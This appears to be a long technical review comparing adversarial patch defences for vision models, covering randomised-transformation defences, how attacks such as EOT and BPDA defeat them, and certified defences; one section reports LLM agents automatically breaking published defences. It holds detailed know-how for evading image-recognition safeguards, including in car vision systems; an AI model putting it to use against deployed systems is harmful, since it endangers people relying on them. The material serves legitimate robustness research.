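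STRAP-ViT's comparison table lists LGS at 70.6% against a 40-pixel Brown patch, without mentioning this result. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite Chiang's paper, but only as an example of a certified defence. The table gives Jedi the same score as LGS, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. LGS may well score 70.6% against a fixed patch, but that figure doesn't predict its accuracy against an adaptive attacker. The same applies to the table's 78.8% for STRAP-ViT.

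### Eleven defences on one benchmark

A much broader comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, followed in 2025. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University and Wuhan University tested nine empirical defences and two certified ones. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 images, for a dataset of 94,000 images. Most of the patches are meant to hide people from the detector, so the attacker puts a copy on every person in the picture.

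The nine empirical defences look for patches in different ways:

- SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch.
- Adyolo and NAPGuard train object detectors to find patches as if they were another kind of object.
- PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) needs no training on patches. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general-purpose network for outlining objects, to find regions that don't fit their surroundings.
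- NutNet uses an autoencoder trained to reconstruct only clean image content, so that patches come out badly.
- DIFFender locates and repairs patches with a diffusion model, a generative network that works by random sampling.
- Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the detector.
- LGS and Jedi use sharp pixel changes and entropy.

The score is average precision (AP) for people, on the same 0 to 100 scale as the mAP used for DETR. Averaged over the detectors, AP was 92.7 on clean images and 30.7 on patched images without a defence. The table also lists the adaptive attack that each defence faced. Its last column contains only descriptions because the researchers present the adaptive scores in a chart and discuss them in words.

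| Defence | AP, clean images | AP, fixed patches | Adaptive attack | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | Copied from its developers | Did worse than DIFFender |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | Patch has to match its surroundings | Largely held |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | Defence's output in the loss | Did worse than PAD |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | Smoothness term in the loss | Failed more easily than Zmask and Jedi |
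| Adyolo | 92.7 | 63.1 | Defence's output in the loss | Did worse than PAD |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | Copied from its developers | Failed easily |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | Copied from its developers | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | Copied from its developers | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | Copied from its developers | Did better than NutNet |

In the tests with fixed patches, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors best despite being only average at locating them. The STRAP-ViT paper does not report a detection rate. Reporting one would help to explain its results, but it could therefore not replace robust accuracy.

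Whether the researchers filled the suspicious regions with black, grey or inpainted content made little difference overall, and the choice of defence mattered much more. If the method of repair also matters little for tokens, STRAP-ViT's random transformations are worth having only against adaptive attackers.

Even without an adaptive attacker, SAC left an AP of only 4.2 against AdvCloak, one of the 13 attacks. After the researchers retrained SAC on their new dataset, with AdvCloak held out, AP rose to 71.3. A detector that learns from examples of patches depends heavily on which examples it gets. STRAP-ViT avoids this problem because it needs only clean images for its reference.

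### The case for random and universal defences

The researchers conclude that three kinds of defence are relatively robust to adaptive attacks.

The first kind relies on a complex model. PAD held up, in their view, because SAM is hard to optimise against. The second kind, which uses random models, also did better. They attribute DIFFender's advantage over NutNet to the random sampling in its diffusion model, which makes it harder to train a patch. The third kind targets a property that all effective patches share. Jedi looks for high entropy and Zmask for excessive activation, and a patch that suppresses either one also becomes less harmful. LGS looks for sharp pixel changes, which not all effective patches have, so a smoother patch can get past it.

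This is the best independent evidence in favour of STRAP-ViT's approach. STRAP-ViT's transformations are random, and its detector is related to Jedi's. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the JSD after observing that the entropy of a token's channel distribution rises when a patch overlaps the token. STRAP-ViT relies on the same trade-off between hiding a patch and keeping it effective.

The benchmark also supports that trade-off. Two of the attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, use generative models to make patches that look like ordinary pictures of dogs. SAC changed the AP by 0.2 points or less against these attacks, but the patches were also much weaker. Without a defence, they left the AP at 73.5 and 71.2, while three attacks without this restriction lowered it to between 33.9 and 44.4. Looking natural to a person and having a low JSD are different constraints, but both leave the attacker with fewer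 patches to choose from.

### How strong the adaptive attacks were

The adaptive attacks described in the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* support these conclusions less strongly than the size of the benchmark suggests. For five of the nine defences (SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet), the researchers replicated attacks published by the defences' own developers instead of independently trying to break them. The replications keep any weaknesses of the original attacks, and the one on Jedi used only a rough constraint on entropy. SAC did fail against its developers' attack, so not all of these attacks were weak.

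PAD's result comes from a new attack, but the attack never used the defence's gradient. The researchers say they could not trace gradients through SAM, so they required the patch to resemble its surroundings in meaning and appearance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues placed the same kind of indirect constraint on patches when they tested ODDR and STRAP-ViT. SAM is a neural network with public weights, so an attacker could in principle differentiate through it and approximate the discrete steps around it. DW also contained a step without a usable gradient, and a crude approximation was enough to break the defence.

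The main obstacle to an adaptive attack on PAD may be computing time. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so 1,000 optimisation steps on one image would take more than eight hours, not counting gradient computation. This protects PAD against attackers with limited computing resources, but also makes it too slow for most uses.

The evidence for randomness comes from comparing two defences, DIFFender and NutNet, which also use different generative models and faced different attacks. DIFFender's published code was incomplete, so the researchers had to rebuild parts of it from the paper.

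Jedi, Zmask and DIFFender also had less room to fall because their average scores against fixed patches were the three lowest. They recovered 25 to 28 of the 62 points lost to the patches, while NutNet recovered 46. A small drop under adaptive attack could mean that a defence is hard to evade or that it stopped few patches to begin with, so readers need the final score as well as the size of the drop.

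Detection also differs from classification in ways that could help the defender. The benchmark uses only universal patches, which are harder to make than image-specific ones. Ten of the 11 detectors are convolutional. The other, Deformable DETR, uses a form of attention in which one key cannot easily capture every query, but ordinary patches still cut its AP from 92.2 to 4.6. Eight of the nine empirical defences had their lowest average score on this detector. The patches were placed on the people to be detected, so the result is little evidence about attention capture, but it gives no reason to expect these defences to work better on transformers.

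### Attacks written by AI agents

Independent attacks are scarce partly because they take expert time and earn little credit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the work instead. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simpler versions from a self-study course. In its March 2025 preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that later analysis has defeated more than thirty peer-reviewed defences, and that researchers seldom regard breaking another as a contribution in itself.

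An AI agent can read the paper and the code, and must produce altered versions of 1,000 images. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. Chiang's attacks on LGS and DW would easily meet that standard, but the 15% drop in STRAP-ViT's own adaptive test would not.

In the conference version, an ensemble of the strongest agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. The best single agent reported, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. On the exercises they scored 79% and 75%, so success on tidy code is a poor guide to success on research code. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

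In the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at that time, got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It carried out a useful one-step attack on 13 and a successful full attack on 11. Most failures to make a defence differentiable came from operations without a simple gradient. Some randomised defences stopped the agent earlier because their outputs changed from run to run and it concluded that its own working code was wrong. A randomised defence could therefore look robust in an automated test that never properly attacked it.

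These attacks made faint changes to whole images, and an agent would need different instructions to make patches. To attack STRAP-ViT, an agent would also have to implement the defence from its paper first. The language model cost \$0.51 to \$3.74 per defence in the preprint, so expense would hardly be an obstacle.

### Why some defences failed and others held

The defences differed most clearly in whether the attacker could follow a gradient through them. LGS and DW lost most of their accuracy once Chiang and colleagues found a way to do so. Adyolo and NAPGuard, whose outputs went directly into the attacker's loss, did worse than PAD, whose gradient nobody used. Testing many defences and scoring them against fixed patches cannot make up for the lack of a gradient-based attack. LGS had the fourth-highest average on fixed patches but was still one of the easier defences to evade.

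There is a stronger argument for Jedi and Zmask than for PAD. A defence that relies on a hard-to-compute gradient is safe only until an attacker approximates that gradient, but a signal that every effective patch must produce would remain useful even if the attacker had a perfect gradient. Nobody has shown that entropy or excessive activation is such a signal, because the attacks that failed to suppress them came from the defences' own developers.

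STRAP-ViT lacks the protection that complexity may give PAD, because its score takes little compute to calculate and differentiate. DIFFender's randomness affects both finding the patch and repairing it, whereas STRAP-ViT selects tokens by a fixed rule and draws random numbers only afterwards. An attacker who keeps the harmful tokens from being selected therefore avoids the randomness entirely.

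## Randomised transformations under adaptive attack

Even if STRAP-ViT's detector selects the harmful tokens, the transformations must still stop a patch designed to withstand them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they will, because choosing them at random prevents attackers from using expectation over transformation (EOT) to make a patch immune. Developers of other randomised defences have made similar arguments for years, and attackers have usually proved them wrong.

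### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, each claimed, without proof, to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which meant that following the gradient no longer led to harmful images, although such images still existed. The paper's attacks defeated six of these defences completely and the seventh partly.

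A defence can make gradients useless by including a non-differentiable step, such as rounding. Attackers can get around this with BPDA, which Naseer and colleagues used in its crudest form against LGS. In the general form, the attacker runs the real step in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For example, one of the nine defences turned each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, and its developers measured 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. When the attacker approximated each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp, accuracy fell to 0%. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well made some attacks many times weaker and others useless.

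A randomised defence obfuscates the gradient by drawing a new transformation each time it runs. An attacker who differentiates through a single draw optimises the patch against that draw only. Attackers can get around this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws. They need to know the distribution the defence draws from, but not which transformation it will draw.

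One of the nine defences resized a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and padded it at random to 331, which allows 12,528 placements. Its developers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of placements and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten random draws.

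### How averaging recovers the gradient

For one pixel, the gradient from draw $i$ is the true average gradient plus noise, $g_i = \bar g + e_i$. If the draws are independent and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ draws has noise of only $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\frac{|\bar g|}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{|\bar g|}{\sigma}.$$

Averaging the gradient over 100 random draws raises its signal-to-noise ratio from 0.1 to 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. With normally distributed noise, a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, compared with 84% for the mean of 100 draws.

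The number of possible outcomes doesn't appear in the formula, so a defence with a billion equally likely outcomes is no harder to average over than one with ten, if the gradient varies as much from draw to draw. But an attacker who takes too few draws will overestimate the defence. *Stochastic Security* (2020) puts the usual number of draws at about 10 to 30. At a ratio of 0.1, even 30 draws give the right sign only 71% of the time.

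Attackers don't always have to average over random draws at every step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues used a single draw per step to attack five randomised defences that others had already broken with EOT. Ordinary PGD, with smaller steps or more of them, still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. It broke random resizing and padding in 200 steps, so it sampled at most 1.6% of the 12,528 possible placements.

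Taking many steps averages out some of the randomness, even with one random draw per step. If the gradient's sign is right 54% of the time, 1,000 steps move a pixel a net 80 steps or so in the right direction, with a random error of about 32 steps. This assumes that the right direction stays the same. With more randomness, averaging several draws at each step becomes useful. Against heavy random noise, Gao and colleagues reached 40.3% targeted success with 100 steps of ten draws, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw.

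### BaRT and its re-evaluation

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019, took randomness much further. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the defence draws image transformations from ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and colour changes, and applies them in random order with random parameters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts $n!/(n-k)!$ possible sequences of $k$ transformations out of $n$ and concludes that this number makes it very hard for an attacker to prepare. Choosing five transformations out of 25 gives about 6.4 million sequences.

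BaRT's developers tested it with EOT and BPDA together, and reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) repeated the test with better gradients in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. The original code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the defence and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their attack ran for 40 steps and could change every pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

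| Gradient used by the attacker | Full BaRT, 26 transformations | Differentiable ones only, 21 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Trained networks as stand-ins, as in the original test | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Each transformation treated as leaving the image unchanged | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The networks used to approximate BaRT's transformations worked worse in the attack than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. They were small convolutional networks in which an output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so they couldn't imitate a crop that moves content across the picture. They had also been trained on unaltered images, but in the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already changed. Most of BaRT's transformations have exact gradients, which the original test hadn't used.

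Sitawarin and colleagues then asked whether a better choice of transformations would withstand attack. They used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly each of 33 differentiable transformations was applied, aiming for the highest accuracy under attack. On Imagenette, the resulting defence had an accuracy of 89.0% on clean images, 70.8% under standard EOT and 6.3% under their improved attack.

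The improved attack also averages over random draws, but it has a less noisy gradient and a better optimiser. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the class scores first, then maximises the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one. It also gives more weight to the gradient through the network's skip connections and combines several momentum terms in the optimiser. Accuracy stopped falling at 23% with only the new optimiser, and at 51% with the other two changes but no momentum. The complete attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

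Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained their adaptive patch with standard EOT, and reported limited success. This can be weak evidence of robustness. In Sitawarin's tests, an attacker who used only standard EOT would have overestimated the tuned defence's accuracy by 64 points. The improvements to the attack should also be applicable to STRAP-ViT, since a vision transformer's residual connections are skip connections.

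Random transformations retained some value on CIFAR-10, where the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy under the same attack. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) counts BaRT among the few defences that still show robustness to tailored attacks, and cites a similar figure of 29%. But in Sitawarin's comparison, adversarial training without randomness did better on both datasets, scoring 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette, where the tuned defence scored 6.3%.

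### Robustness that disappears when the model adapts

A model is invariant to a random transformation if its prediction is the same for every draw. Gao and colleagues point out that a perfectly invariant model gains nothing from the defence, because it behaves the same with or without the transformation. Yet developers usually train models to be invariant, because the transformation would otherwise reduce accuracy on clean images.

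Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off for a simple case. Each input is a single number, normally distributed around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with variance 1. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The attacker can shift the number by $\varepsilon$, and the defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. The table gives the results of their formulas for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$.

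| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Survival rate: still right after the attack, among inputs right before it | Robust accuracy, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues find that the survival rate rises when the defence adds noise, then falls back as the classifier adapts, and that voting over many draws of the noise removes the gain entirely. Counted over all inputs, the noise never helps, because it causes more errors than it prevents. The survival rate rises only because the noise has already caused errors on many of the inputs where the attack would have succeeded.

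The same pattern held on real images when the defence used up to six BaRT transformations and a vote over 500 predictions. Fine-tuning the model on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

This argument applies only partly to STRAP-ViT, which doesn't retrain the model and transforms only a few of the 196 tokens, so it can alter them drastically with little loss of clean accuracy. Among other remedies, Gao and colleagues recommend a defence whose randomness changes the model's answer only on adversarial inputs, and token segregation is meant to do this.

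### Randomness inside the transformer

Gong, Dong and colleagues, in *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer* (2024), add randomness to self-attention. Each attention head receives an extra token $r$ of random numbers, which contributes outside the softmax. With $q_i$ for the query of token $i$, and $k_r$ and $v_r$ for the key and value of the random token, the head's output becomes

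$$y_i' = y_i + (q_i \cdot k_r)\, v_r,$$

where $y_i$ is the ordinary output. The defence draws one random token, then computes another from it that should make the attacker's gradients as different as possible. Each head uses one of the two at random. With 12 blocks of eight heads, this gives $2^{96}$ combinations, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$.

This enormous number gave almost no protection on its own. Six transformers with random tokens but no adversarial training kept between 0% and 0.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of ordinary PGD, which made faint changes to the whole image. Adding random tokens to adversarial training raised a small ViT's accuracy under PGD from 51.5% to 52.9%. This gain is hardly larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was about one point.

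The gain looked larger under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes a stronger form of PGD. Random tokens raised the smallest DeiT's accuracy from 45.5% to 50.4%. But that is slightly higher than the 50.1% left by plain PGD. AutoAttack should do more damage than PGD, so the randomness probably interfered with it. Sitawarin and colleagues saw this in their test, where AutoAttack left 85.5% accuracy and their improved attack left 6.3%. They explain that AutoAttack usually stops at the first misclassification, which may be due to a lucky random draw. In their main experiments, Gong and colleagues used standard attacks from a public library, without averaging gradients over random draws.

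The evaluation didn't include patches, and the formula gives little reason to expect the defence to work against them. The random token is outside the softmax, so it takes no attention weight from the image tokens. A patch that has captured a head's attention keeps its full share, and the defence adds a random vector to the result. Making the random token stronger doesn't solve this. At four times the usual strength, clean accuracy on the smallest DeiT fell from 80.7% to 60.2%, and accuracy under PGD also fell.

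Gu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, randomise the tokens that enter the model. They swap the position vectors of randomly chosen image squares, drop some squares at random, or ignore random dimensions of the queries and keys. The attacker they consider doesn't know the model's weights and can only submit images and see the output. Such an attacker typically makes a small change to the image and keeps it if the model's confidence in the correct class falls. Random variation in the output makes that test unreliable.

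In this setting, attacks on a small ViT failed on 1.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images without a defence, 90.6% with random dropping and 92.6% with random permutation. Neither defence changed clean accuracy much. Random resizing and padding, which white-box attackers had defeated completely, made the same attack fail on 89.5% of images, so the protection depends on the attacker's limited knowledge. It also varies with the attack, and charts for two other query methods show failure rates of only about 30% to 60%.

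Randomly permuting tokens or dropping image squares gives little protection against a white-box patch attacker. Permutation changes a token's apparent position but not its content. If the defence drops 10% of the squares, a patch on one square survives in 90% of draws, and a patch that fills nine squares loses about one of them on average.

### Repeated attempts

A deterministic defence gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. With a random defence, an attacker who fails can try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor". If the model classifies an attacked image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent draw, it gets all of $N$ draws right with probability $p^N$. With a 15% chance of an error per draw, ten draws give the attacker at least one error with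 probability

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%.$$

For a single image, this holds whenever the defence makes a new independent draw each time. For a set of images, 80% is an upper limit, because individual images may differ widely from the 15% average.

| How an average error rate of 15% arises | Images with at least one error in ten draws |
|---|---|
| Every image fails in 15% of draws | 80% |
| Half the images fail in 30% of draws, the rest never | 49% |
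| 15% of the images always fail, the rest never | 15% |

In the adaptive test of STRAP-ViT, accuracy fell by at most 15%, but a single accuracy figure isn't enough to determine which row applies. Running the defence ten times on each attacked image would settle this with almost no extra work.

Successive camera frames can give an attacker these repeated attempts, since a defence in a car's vision system would presumably make a new draw for every frame. But frames taken a moment apart share the same angle and light, so a patch that is hard to see in one will usually be hard to see in the next. Retries help the attacker if one wrong frame is enough to trigger braking, but if the car acts only when at least six of ten frames agree, an attack with an independent 15% chance of success per frame has about a 0.14% chance of succeeding over those ten frames.

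The obvious fix, if the defence doesn't need fresh randomness to work, is to draw the random numbers once and reuse them. Lucas and colleagues tested this on three defences by fixing the random seed. Two lost almost nothing. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Most of its robustness therefore came from the denoising. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the attack used in the test, part of AutoAttack, copes badly with randomness. These results also weaken the object-detection benchmark's case for randomness, which was based on DIFFender.

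### Fifteen compositions per token

STRAP-ViT's algorithm picks one of the seven subsets of its three transformations with equal probability, then an order. The rarest compositions use all three transformations, and each has a 1 in 42 chance of being drawn. An attack of 1,000 steps with 20 draws per step would sample each of these about 480 times for every selected token. The attacker won't see all the joint combinations for several tokens equally often, but the attack on random resizing shows that an attack can succeed without this.

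Nobody has published how much STRAP-ViT's gradient varies between draws. Sitawarin and colleagues measured this variation for their own defence, for example by counting how often the sign of one draw's gradient matched the sign of the mean gradient. The same measurement on STRAP-ViT would give a rough idea of how many draws an attacker needs.

Choosing transformations at random can help even against a perfect optimiser, but only if patches that work against one transformation tend to fail against others. Suppose a defence has two transformations, A and B. The best patch against A fools the model 60% of the time under A and 10% under B, and the reverse is true of the best patch against B. If the defender always uses A, the attacker can succeed 60% of the time. If the defender picks A or B with equal probability, either patch succeeds 35% of the time, though a compromise patch may do better.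 A patch that works 55% of the time under both would reduce the benefit of randomising to five percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues found that randomness rarely benefits a defence unless it has a principled role, which suggests that such compromises usually exist.

Choosing transformations at random can weaken a defence if some of the options are poor. The softmax is the only one of the three transformations that reliably leaves little of a token's own content in the residual stream. With four selected tokens, at least one does not receive the softmax in 89% of draws, and none receives it in 3.4%. A patch that worked only when none received it would appear to fail in an ordinary test, but at 30 frames per second it would still cause about ten errors in ten seconds. Sitawarin and colleagues note that an attacker who needs only one error should optimise differently from EOT, because the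 average matters much less. Comparing STRAP-ViT with a version that always applies the softmax would show whether the random choice improves the defence.

### From faint perturbations to patches

Nearly all of this evidence concerns faint changes to whole images, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to patches. The mathematics of averaging and repeated attempts still applies unchanged, as does the warning about weak attacks.

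BaRT has to leave an image recognisable, so it can never destroy everything that might be adversarial. STRAP-ViT can almost delete a selected token, because the model can work without a few of them. If it did so in every draw, averaging gradients over draws wouldn't help the attacker, since almost no gradient would be left to recover.

Compression and mild blurring can erase changes of a few brightness levels, but a patch can use the full range of colours, which makes it harder to erase. Patch attackers are also used to averaging over random transformations, and for a universal patch this needs no extra passes through the model. If a step uses 50 different images, the attacker can apply a separate random draw of the transformations to each one and so average over 50 draws.

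### What randomness costs the attacker

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence does not become more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is right for judging what a defence can withstand, but needing 100 times as much computation could still make an attack less likely if the attacker has to process thousands of images one by one. The extra computation matters much less for a printed patch, which the attacker makes once and uses many times. At the speed estimated earlier for a T4 graphics processor, 1,000 steps with 100 draws each would take 25 to 50 minutes.

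The defenders' case is stronger for attackers who can only send queries. Gao and colleagues agree that randomness makes an attack harder when the attacker knows little about the transformations and can make few queries. They add that such an attacker may be able to infer the transformations and compute the average over them on a local copy. STRAP-ViT would be fairly easy to copy because it runs on public models without retraining and its transformations are in the paper. The attacker would have to guess the ranges of the random parameters and estimate the clean reference from ordinary photographs, but could then train the patch on the copy without sending any queries.

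## Defences that come with a proof

STRAP-ViT and the detectors before it have to find the patch, which an attacker can try to hide. Certified defences work without locating the patch. They run the classifier on many partial copies of the image, chosen so that a patch of a given size can't appear in all of them. They then combine the predictions using a rule whose result no such patch can change.

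Chiang and colleagues, who broke LGS and digital watermarking, also published the first certified defence against patches. It calculated how much a patch could change the values inside the network, which required too much computation for ImageNet. In the comparison in *PatchCleanser*, it has 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, for patches covering 2.4% of the image.

### A vote among narrow strips

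Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, adapted a voting method that Levine and Feizi had introduced for convolutional networks. Their defence, Smoothed ViT, blanks out all of the image except a vertical strip, usually 19 pixels wide, and classifies what is left. It repeats this with a strip starting at each of the 224 pixel columns, wrapping round from the right edge to the left, and outputs the class with the most votes.

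A patch can change a vote only if part of it shows in the strip. Suppose it is 32 pixels wide and occupies columns 100 to 131. A strip that starts at column $s$ covers columns $s$ to $s+18$, so it touches the patch if $s$ is anywhere from 82 to 131. That makes 50 strips. For a patch of width $m$ and strips of width $b$, the number is

$$\Delta = m + b - 1 = 32 + 19 - 1 = 50.$$

The other 174 strips contain the same pixels as in the clean image, so their votes can't change, however well the attacker knows the model.

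At worst, the attacker moves all 50 votes from the winning class to the runner-up. Each moved vote reduces the lead by two, so the winner $c$ is safe if

$$n_c > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$ on the clean image. Here the lead has to be more than 100 votes. If 165 strips vote "dog" and 59 vote "wolf", the lead is 106, and the attacker can reduce it only to 115 against 109. With 160 votes against 64, the lead is 96, and the attacker could in principle turn it into 110 against 114. When only two classes receive votes, the winner needs at least 163 of the 224.

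Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly, with a large enough lead that the patch could not change the result. For ViT-B on ImageNet, Salman and colleagues report 38.3% against a 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image. Clean accuracy is 69.3%, compared with 81.8% for an undefended ViT-B. The true accuracy under attack is probably higher than 38.3%, because the proof assumes the attacker controls the vote from every strip the patch touches, even a strip that contains only one column of the patch.

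Wider strips contain more of the object, but a patch also touches more of them. When strips are 37 pixels wide, a patch can touch 68 of them, so the lead has to exceed 136 votes. Certified accuracy still stayed at 38.2%, and clean accuracy rose to 73.2%. The votes must have become more unanimous, which roughly offset the larger lead required.

### Why transformers suit this method

A convolutional network has to process the blank part of the image, but a transformer can drop every token whose image square is completely blank, because each remaining token carries its own position vector. Salman and colleagues found that dropping these tokens barely changed accuracy on the strips.

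A 19-pixel strip overlaps two of the 14 columns of image squares, or three at some alignments, so the transformer processes 28 or 42 image tokens instead of 196. The average is about 30, so 224 strips should take about as much computation as 34 ordinary passes. The published timings are close to this estimate. For a batch of 1,024 images, ViT-B took 0.95 seconds without the defence and 31.5 seconds with it, 33 times as long. ResNet-50 went from 0.67 to 149.5 seconds, nearly 224 times as long. Using only every tenth strip reduced ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds, with 68.3% clean accuracy and 36.9% certified accuracy.

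Transformers also classify the strips more accurately. With the same strips, certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch was 31.6% for ViT-S and 18.3% for the similarly sized ResNet-50. Salman's group expected this because self-attention can concentrate on the visible part of the image from the first layer. This flexibility helps the model ignore missing squares, but it also lets a patch attract attention.

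In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model specifically for this task. In the first stage, the model receives about 60% of the image and learns to reconstruct tokens for the whole. Later stages reduce the visible part to a narrow strip, from which the model reconstructs the surrounding area. With 37-pixel strips, their ViT-B reached 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image.

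They also restricted self-attention to the tokens within each strip, so the model can process several separate strips in one pass without mixing their contents. This reduces the number of passes from 224 to 37.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

A 19-pixel strip shows less than 9% of the image. PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, instead hides a small area and shows the rest. For a 32-pixel patch, it uses 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels by default, placed at six positions along each axis. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, so any upright 32-pixel patch fits inside at least one of them.

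One of the 36 masked copies is therefore free of the patch, but the defender doesn't know which. The algorithm in *PatchCleanser* has three steps:

1. Classify all 36 copies. If they agree, return their class.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose class differs from the majority's and add every mask to it in turn. If its class never changes, return that class.
3. If no copy passes the second step, return the majority class.

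The proof requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under every possible pair of masks. Suppose it is, and the attacker then adds a patch that mask $M$ covers. The copy under $M$ looks exactly like the clean image under $M$, so its class is correct and stays correct under any second mask. None of the steps can then return a wrong class:

- In the first step, the copies can't all agree on a wrong class, because the copy under $M$ is right.
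- In the second step, a copy with a wrong class can't pass, because adding $M$ removes the patch and gives the right class.
- In the third step, the majority can't be wrong, because the copy under $M$ would then have been in the minority and passed the second step.

This argument does not depend on the network's architecture. With ViT-B/16, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% without the defence, and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. With a ResNet, certified accuracy was 53.0%. The gain over strip voting makes sense because two masks hide at most about 16% of the image, so the object usually remains visible.

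*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) examines how to train classifiers for PatchCleanser. *PatchDEMUX* (May 2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several correct labels, and describes it as still the state of the art among certified defences for single-label classification.

### Detecting an attack instead of recovering the answer

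Smoothed ViT and PatchCleanser offer certified recovery, which guarantees that the model returns the right class despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only that the model either returns the right class or raises an alarm, so an attacker can't cause an unnoticed error but can still stop the system from answering.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) uses the transformer's tokens for certified detection. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three image squares along each axis, so PatchCensor hides a three-by-three block of tokens by stopping the other tokens from attending to them. It repeats this for all 144 possible positions of the block. If all 144 predictions match the one made with no tokens hidden, PatchCensor accepts the answer; otherwise it raises an alarm. Unlike PatchCensor, STRAP-ViT lets the other tokens attend to the ones it has transformed.

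Suppose a clean image passes this test with the right class. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one block hides it completely, so the prediction made with that block is still right. The attacked image can pass only if every other prediction agrees with that one, in which case the answer is also right.

Detection is easier to certify because the classifier only has to classify correctly under each single mask, whereas PatchCleanser requires it to do so under every pair. When Xiang and colleagues ran an earlier detection method, Minority Reports, with the same masks as PatchCleanser, it certified up to 74.3% of images.

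PatchCensor's clean accuracy of 81.8% includes correct predictions that come with an alarm. Its certified accuracy against 2% patches, which Huang and colleagues give as 67.1% in the abstract and 69.4% in the results table, is the share of clean images that the model classifies correctly without an alarm. The model therefore classifies another 12% to 15% of clean images correctly but raises a false alarm on them. For a system that has to stop at every alarm, certified accuracy is the more realistic measure of performance on clean images.

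| Defence | What each prediction uses | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
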